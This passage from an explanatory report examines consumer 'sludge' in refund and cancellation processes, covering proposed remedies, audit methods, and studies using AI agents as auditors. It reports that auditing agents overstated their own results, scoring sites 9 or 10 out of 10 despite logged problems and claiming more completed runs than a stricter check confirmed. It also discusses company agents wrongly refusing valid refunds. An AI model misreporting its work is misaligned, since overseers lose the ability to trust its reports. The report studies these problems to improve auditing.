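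Companies would pay to build this. A large retailer could manage it easily, but a small shop would probably have to rely on its payment or website provider. People without agents would benefit if companies offered the same format as a short web form, but would be worse off if companies used it as an excuse to close their phone lines.

A claim format doesn't give a company a reason to approve claims. In the game, it would reduce the cost of filing and checking a claim, but stalling would still save the company close to $19. The format would mainly help by making delays and refusals easy to count.

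#### Refundable deposits

Someone who makes a claim could pay a small deposit and get it back if the claim is valid. An hour on hold takes the same time from everyone, but a deposit would cost people with bad claims much more than people with good ones. With a $5 deposit, a claim with a 90% chance of success would cost 50 cents on average, while one with a 5% chance would cost $4.75. Sending 1,000 of the weaker claims would cost about $4,750.

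The Financial Ombudsman Service has tried something similar. Since April 2025, it has charged professional representatives £250 for each case beyond a free allowance, and it refunds £175 if the customer wins. Customers who complain for themselves pay nothing. Representatives withdrew or abandoned more than a third of their complaints in the year before the fee, and 19% between April and December 2025, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Their new cases about unaffordable lending fell from 13,200 in the last quarter of 2024 to 4,800 in the last quarter of 2025.

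The service credits its measures as a whole, not just the fee, for better-prepared complaints. Total complaints fell to their lowest level in two years, which suggests that more AI use doesn't have to overwhelm an ombudsman.

A deposit is hardest on people who can't spare the money or who have an honest claim that is difficult to prove. The British approach mostly avoids this by charging only businesses that make claims for others. An agent's maker could also pay, although it would probably pass the cost on to its users or turn down small claims. The company that owes the refund shouldn't keep lost deposits, because it would then earn $5 from every claim it refused.

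#### Limits on duplicate claims

A company could accept only one open claim per purchase and add any later messages to the same case. This would stop an agent from sending 20 copies to 20 employees, and it is easy for the company to do if the order number identifies the purchase. An ombudsman would need to check people's identities to enforce a limit, and those checks are harder to pass for people without a phone or official documents.

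The limit would also hurt people whose first claim got lost or contained a mistake, so they need a way to correct it. In the game, a limit can make things worse if the company is free to stall. The company could leave the first claim "under review" for months and reject every new one as a duplicate. Schmitz and colleagues also note that limiting the number of requests doesn't make them shorter. Ombudsmen might need a page limit too, with exceptions for complicated cases.

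#### Automatic payment after a deadline

The law could require a company to pay a small claim automatically if it doesn't answer within, say, 14 days. The company could still refuse, but it would have to give a reason the customer could challenge. This would address the source of the arms race, because a company that stalled until the deadline would have to pay anyway. German law already does something similar by letting customers cancel immediately if a website has no proper cancellation button.

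Some false claims would get through. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 claims and misses the deadline on 200 of them. If 5% of those 200 are false and worth an average of $90, the shop loses $900, or 90 cents per claimant. By comparison, a $30 hassle cost takes $25.50 from the average claimant in the baseline model. If fraudsters learned which shops were slow, and half of the 200 claims were false as a result, the shop's loss would rise to $9 per claimant.

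Companies would bear these losses at first, and honest customers might later pay for some of them through higher prices. Small businesses would be most at risk because one employee's illness could make them miss a week of deadlines. Lawmakers could reduce the losses by limiting automatic payment to small amounts and confirmed purchases, and by giving small companies more time.

Automatic payment would help people without agents more than the other proposals would. A company couldn't wear them down with repeated delays, so they would need to file only one claim and wait for an answer. They would still need to know they had a claim and be able to file it, and some would need help challenging a refusal.

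## Auditing a process for sludge

Someone has to measure the friction in a process before a regulator can fine a company for stalling or order it to drop a needless step. A sludge audit does this by recording what people have to do at each step, how long it takes, who gives up and what the step is for. A company can audit itself. Regulators, researchers and consumer groups can also audit it from outside, though they usually see less.

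### The method

Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* called on companies and governments to audit themselves for sludge regularly, using detailed calculations or a rough description of what they require. The government of New South Wales (NSW), an Australian state, turned the idea into a standard procedure. One part of the procedure measures the time and cost of each step, and the other rates the customer's experience of it on a set of "sludge scales", according to NSW Government's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*. NSW and the OECD then ran a joint programme in which 16 governments from 14 countries audited their own services.

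For a company's cancellation or refund process, the method comes down to six steps:

1. Map the process from the moment the customer decides to act, because finding the right form may be the hardest part. The OECD advises auditors to map several routes, since people switch from the website to the phone or start again.
2. Time each step, and record waiting separately from work. Twenty minutes of typing and three weeks of silence are different burdens.
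3. Count the documents the customer has to supply and the times they have to contact the company.
4. Record where people give up.
5. Identify who is affected. A step that is easy for most customers may stop those who are deaf, ill or not fluent in the language.
6. Judge whether each step has a purpose that justifies it. Sunstein's cost-benefit test applies here, and so does the question of whether the step has become outdated.

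The fourth step has to rely on what people do, because they are bad at predicting their own behavior. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people thought they had about an 80% chance of mailing in a rebate form within 30 days, but only 31% did so. Neither reminders nor telling people how few others had sent the form made a difference. When the researchers removed the need to print and sign a page, the share who mailed the form rose to about 54%.

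Timing a process also misses some of the difficulty. The OECD lists four psychological burdens: searching for information, deciding between unclear options, working out what the rules mean, and emotional strain. Closing a dead parent's phone account may take only ten minutes, but explaining the death to three employees makes it much worse.

The company's explanation isn't enough for the last step. In a talk published as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, an NSW official said that agencies sometimes make a form difficult in order to keep out people who don't qualify. This makes the form harder for everyone and doesn't necessarily keep those people out.

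Auditors should also check their arithmetic. Sunstein estimates that an American airport security programme saves travellers 20 minutes on each of 20 million trips a year, and gives the total as 400 million hours, worth at least $1 billion. The correct total is 400 million minutes, or about 6.7 million hours, worth about $180 million at his rate of $27 an hour.

### What completed audits changed

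An NSW programme that gives away trees has the clearest before-and-after result. After an audit, the planning department simplified the ordering process and cut the time it took customers by 73%. The NSW Government values the time saved at A$213 per order. If it valued all the time at the same rate, an order took about A$292 of a customer's time before the change and takes about A$79 now.

In another audit, of building trade licences, the state rewrote its messages to applicants. Follow-up enquiries fell by 32%, and about 3,000 more applicants a year now get their licences sooner. At Heritage NSW, which protects historic places, an audit of how the agency advises councils on building applications led to a change that cut processing time by 41 hours and freed two employees from manual work.

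Adding a step sometimes improves a process. The NSW Government's *Sludge Academy paves the way to better government services* describes how the state added a question to an application for teacher accreditation. The question prevents a common mistake and saves applicants more than a day. An auditor who only counted steps would have scored this as a change for the worse.

These figures come from the agencies that made the changes, and none of the accounts mentions a comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. At Heritage NSW, for example, the share of permits issued on time rose from 40% in 2022 to the agency's target of 90% in 2024, but the agency had reorganised its teams and bought new technology before its first audit.

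Audits of complaint processes are closer to what consumers face with companies. Ten NSW teams audited their own complaint processes at the same time and compared the results. Waiting was a problem in almost all of them, and the same stage took much longer at some agencies than at others. The comparison is useful because an agency can't easily argue that a stage has to take three weeks if another does it in two days. There may still be good reasons for a difference. For example, a complaint about a teacher has to be handled in a way that is fair to the teacher as well.

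The number of complaints is a poor measure of success. The NSW Government's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026) points out that sludge can increase or decrease that number. Some people complain again because nobody answered, and others give up before they complain.

### Auditing a cancellation

Suppose a video service charges $12 a month. Signing up takes three minutes and requires no documents or calls. Each year, 100,000 subscribers try to cancel, and an audit finds the following:

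| Step | Minutes | People who reach it | People who give up | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cancel link, four menus down | 4 | 100,000 | 10,000 | None | Move the link to the account page |
| Enter a code sent to the customer's phone | 1 | 90,000 | 1,000 | Stops other people from cancelling | Keep |
| Read three retention offers | 3 | 89,000 | 4,000 | Some customers want a discount | Show one offer, next to a cancel button |
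| Call an employee | 22 | 85,000 | 25,000 | Confirms the customer's identity | Remove |
| Confirm, and receive an email | 1 | 60,000 | 0 | Prevents mistakes and provides proof | Keep |

The first row is the hardest to measure, because people who never find the link leave little trace. The company could count searches for "cancel" on its help pages. An outside auditor could ask volunteers to try cancelling and watch where they get stuck.

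Cancelling takes 31 minutes, about ten times as long as signing up. The auditor estimates the total time lost by multiplying the minutes for each step by the number of people who reach it, assuming that people who give up during a step spend as long on it as those who finish it. The total is about 44,800 hours a year, 70% of it on the phone, worth about $672,000 at $15 an hour.

The people who give up probably lose more than that. Some of the 40,000 changed their minds or took an offer, so the auditor has to survey a sample to estimate how many still wanted to leave. If 30,000 did, and each pays for another five months, they lose $1.8 million in total, so an auditor who measured only time would miss most of the harm.

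The phone call takes about 31,000 hours of customers' time, worth roughly $468,000. Even if it stops 60 false cancellations a year that the code would have missed, each costing $50 to reverse, it saves only $3,000. The retention offers are harder to judge because some customers benefit from them, so the auditor keeps one.

With these changes, a customer could cancel in three minutes, the same time it takes to sign up. That allows half a minute to find the link, half a minute for the offer, and a minute each for the code and the confirmation. Even if all 100,000 people finished, they would spend only 5,000 hours a year on it.

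Before deciding what to change, the auditor should break the figures down by group. About 29% of the people who reach the phone call give up there. If the rate is 70% among customers with a hearing impairment, the company should immediately offer them another way to cancel, even if it needs months to redesign the rest of the process.

The company may not want to make any of these changes, since it would lose the $1.8 million. Sunstein accepts that an audit won't persuade a company that profits from sludge, and thinks regulation will often be justified then. An audit could even make things worse by showing managers which step keeps the most subscribers. Sunstein suggests that companies should regularly report the burdens they impose, and that making the reports public may be a good idea. Publication matters a great deal for a process like this one, because customers and regulators have a reason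 to act on the figures even if the company doesn't.

### Sending an AI agent to audit 456 websites

A company can change its cancellation pages the day after an audit, and few regulators have the staff to keep checking thousands of websites by hand. An AI agent could do much of this work cheaply. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested such an agent on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California's privacy law lets people ask these companies for a copy of their data. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, had to find out how to make such a request, explore the form without submitting it, and report any of eight kinds of dark pattern it found, with evidence.

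To check the agent, the researchers first had one person in California go through the process on 100 of the sites, using their own data and recording the screen. Two people then judged the first 40 recordings independently. Their agreement score on the first 20 was 52%, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is complete agreement. After they discussed their differences, the score rose to 74% on the next 20. One of them then judged the remaining 60 alone. The human answers are therefore a reasonable but imperfect standard for judging the agent.

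The agent's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. With only definitions of the patterns, it correctly judged whether a pattern was present 71% of the time. When told to act as a regulatory auditor, it reported more patterns, but many of the additional reports were false, and its accuracy fell to 64%. Adding worked examples raised accuracy to 84%, and examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 87%, although the last increase could be due to chance.

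With the best instructions, the agent was much better at spotting some patterns than others:

| Dark pattern | Share of real cases the agent found | Share of its reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary extra steps | 91% | 95% |
| Barriers, such as a demand for government ID | 86% | 91% |
| Distracting elements that draw attention away | 100% | 84% |
| Instructions scattered over many pages | 73% | 62% |
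| Hidden information | 41% | 85% |

The agent did well when it could see the problem on a single page. It struggled when it had to open collapsed sections or remember a promise made on an earlier page. It is therefore especially likely to miss a buried cancel link. Its accuracy may be lower on other websites, because Sun and colleagues based many of the worked examples on the same 100 sites they used for the test.

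The agent completed the process on 81% of the sites. On the 356 sites that nobody had checked by hand, it reported finishing on 89%, but a stricter check found that it had finished on only 79%. Crashes and timeouts, security checks such as CAPTCHAs, and forms that the agent didn't fully explore each caused about a quarter of the failures.

If the agent couldn't find a way to make a request, Sun and colleagues counted the run as failed and left the site out of their estimates. This could have excluded some of the worst websites, because a hidden request page may itself be a dark pattern. Among the 356 sites, the agent reported unnecessary barriers in 49% of the processes it completed. Since the agent stopped before submitting anything, the study can't show how many companies would have ignored the request or asked for more documents. An audit of refunds would have to continue until the money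 arrives.

Auditing all 456 sites cost roughly $240, or about 52 cents a site. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to find suspicious sites for people to examine. People should also check a random sample of the sites where the agent found nothing, because otherwise they won't see what it missed.

### Friction that stops agents but not people

As more customers send AI agents, an audit that follows only people will miss some of the friction. Jordan and colleagues tested access to government services in 166 countries with two kinds of agent, one that read the code behind each page and one that worked from screenshots. The screenshot agents scored higher in 82 countries and the code-reading agents in 83, with one tie. An auditor who tests with only one kind could easily conclude that a website works for agents when it fails for many of them.

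Conventional ratings of websites are a weak guide to how well agents can reach services. A United Nations index of digital government explained 69% of the differences between countries in how well chatbots described services, but only 24% to 27% of the differences in how well agents reached them. Jordan and colleagues suspect that newer websites do badly when they rely on scripts to build each page and block automated visitors aggressively, but they didn't measure how the sites were built. They also ran the code-reading agents from a single region of the United States, so some agents may have failed because governments restrict foreign visitors.

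Like Sun and colleagues, the researchers found that agents judge their own performance poorly. In early trials, agents gave websites 9 or 10 out of 10 even when their logs recorded serious problems. The researchers then required evidence for each score and had a second model review the logs. Anyone who uses an agent as an auditor should do the same.

The auditor could send both kinds of agent through every step of the video service's cancellation process and record where each one stops. People might find the relocated cancel link in half a minute while the code-reading agent never does, because the link appears only when a mouse pointer moves over a menu. The company can fix this without weakening its security. But if an agent stops at the phone code, the check is working as intended. Jordan and colleagues similarly want governments to open up pages about rules, fees and documents, but accept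 that logins and payments often need friction.

### Testing a company's agent

A company's AI agent is harder to audit than a website because it has no fixed set of pages and may answer the same question differently on another day, so the auditor has to test it on many cases and repeat some of them. Nobody appears to have published such a test of companies' live agents with matched human and AI callers, but auditors could build one from established methods.

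Auditors should start with cases where they know what the company owes. KnownLieBench is a useful model for writing these cases. Suppose an auditor prepares 100 valid refund claims and 100 invalid ones. The auditor needs both kinds because an agent that paid every claim would get a perfect score on the valid ones alone. If the company's agent refuses 30 valid claims and pays 3 invalid ones, its mistakes favour the company ten to one, which calls for an explanation. If it refuses 17 valid claims and pays 16 invalid ones, it is probably just unreliable.

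A company can create test accounts with imaginary orders. Outside researchers can't do this, and they shouldn't make false claims. They can instead recruit customers with real claims and, before anyone contacts the company, have two experts decide what it owes each customer.

To find out whether the company treats AI callers worse, the auditor can divide similar claims at random between people and agents. In a chat, both should send the same messages, except that the agent says it is an AI. Otherwise, one side might get better results only because it wrote more clearly. Small tests can mislead. If 80% of people and 60% of agents get their refunds, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 12 points with 100 claims in each group, but 28 points with 20 in each, so the gap in the smaller test could be due to chance.

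The auditor should then compare outcomes for different groups of customers, because a high overall success rate can hide a low one for some group. Suppose 1,000 people have valid claims and 85% of them get paid. If 900 of them write fluent English and 90% of those 900 get paid, only 40% of the other 100 do. The auditor can check whether language is the cause by submitting the same facts in fluent and in halting English.

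Finally, someone with access to the company's systems should read the agent's instructions, the policy documents it uses and the metrics managers use to judge it. They should check whether the agent has the tools to pay a refund, and look for targets that reward it when customers give up.

An auditor can also change one of the software agent's instructions, keep everything else the same, and rerun all the cases, which would be very difficult in a call centre. If removing "offer store credit first" cuts wrongful refusals from 30 to 8, and repeated runs give similar results, that instruction caused most of the wrongful refusals. The company should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the policy, because any of these can alter the agent's behaviour.

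### Objections to audits

Most outside audits measure friction without revealing whether anyone intended it, so Sun and colleagues describe their results as measurements of design, not findings that a company broke the law. But a customer who spends 22 minutes on a needless call loses the same time whatever the reason. Sunstein considers deliberate sludge morally worse. Intent also matters when a regulator sets a penalty, and the regulator can then ask for instructions, targets and internal messages. The audit can also become evidence. If managers learn that a phone call stops 25,000 people a year and serves almost no purpose, they can't plausibly describe keeping it as an oversight a year later.

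A company might also recognise the auditor and behave better during the test. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce emissions during them. A website could give quick service to visitors from a regulator's network or to accounts with no purchase history. Honest auditing agents are especially easy to spot. Sun and colleagues didn't disguise theirs or try to get past security checks, which stopped it on about 5% of all the sites.

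Using real customers as testers is the best way to keep the company from detecting the test, because it can't identify them if they use their own accounts and have genuine claims. A regulator can also compare the test results with the company's records. If test callers wait 4 minutes and ordinary customers wait 22, the company has either detected the test or had an unusually quiet day, and a second test should show which.

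The hardest objection to answer is that making a process easier for agents may not help people. Jordan and colleagues argue that clear, stable pages with up-to-date information usually help both, which is plausible, but their study didn't test it. A separate channel for agents helps only the customers who use them. Suppose the video service lets agents cancel in one minute but keeps the 31-minute process for everyone else. If half of its customers use agents, the average falls to 16 minutes, and the company can report that it has nearly halved the burden, even though the process is no easier for the other half. An audit should therefore report the results for people and agents separately, and a company shouldn't get credit for improving the average until the process has become easier for people who cancel on their own.
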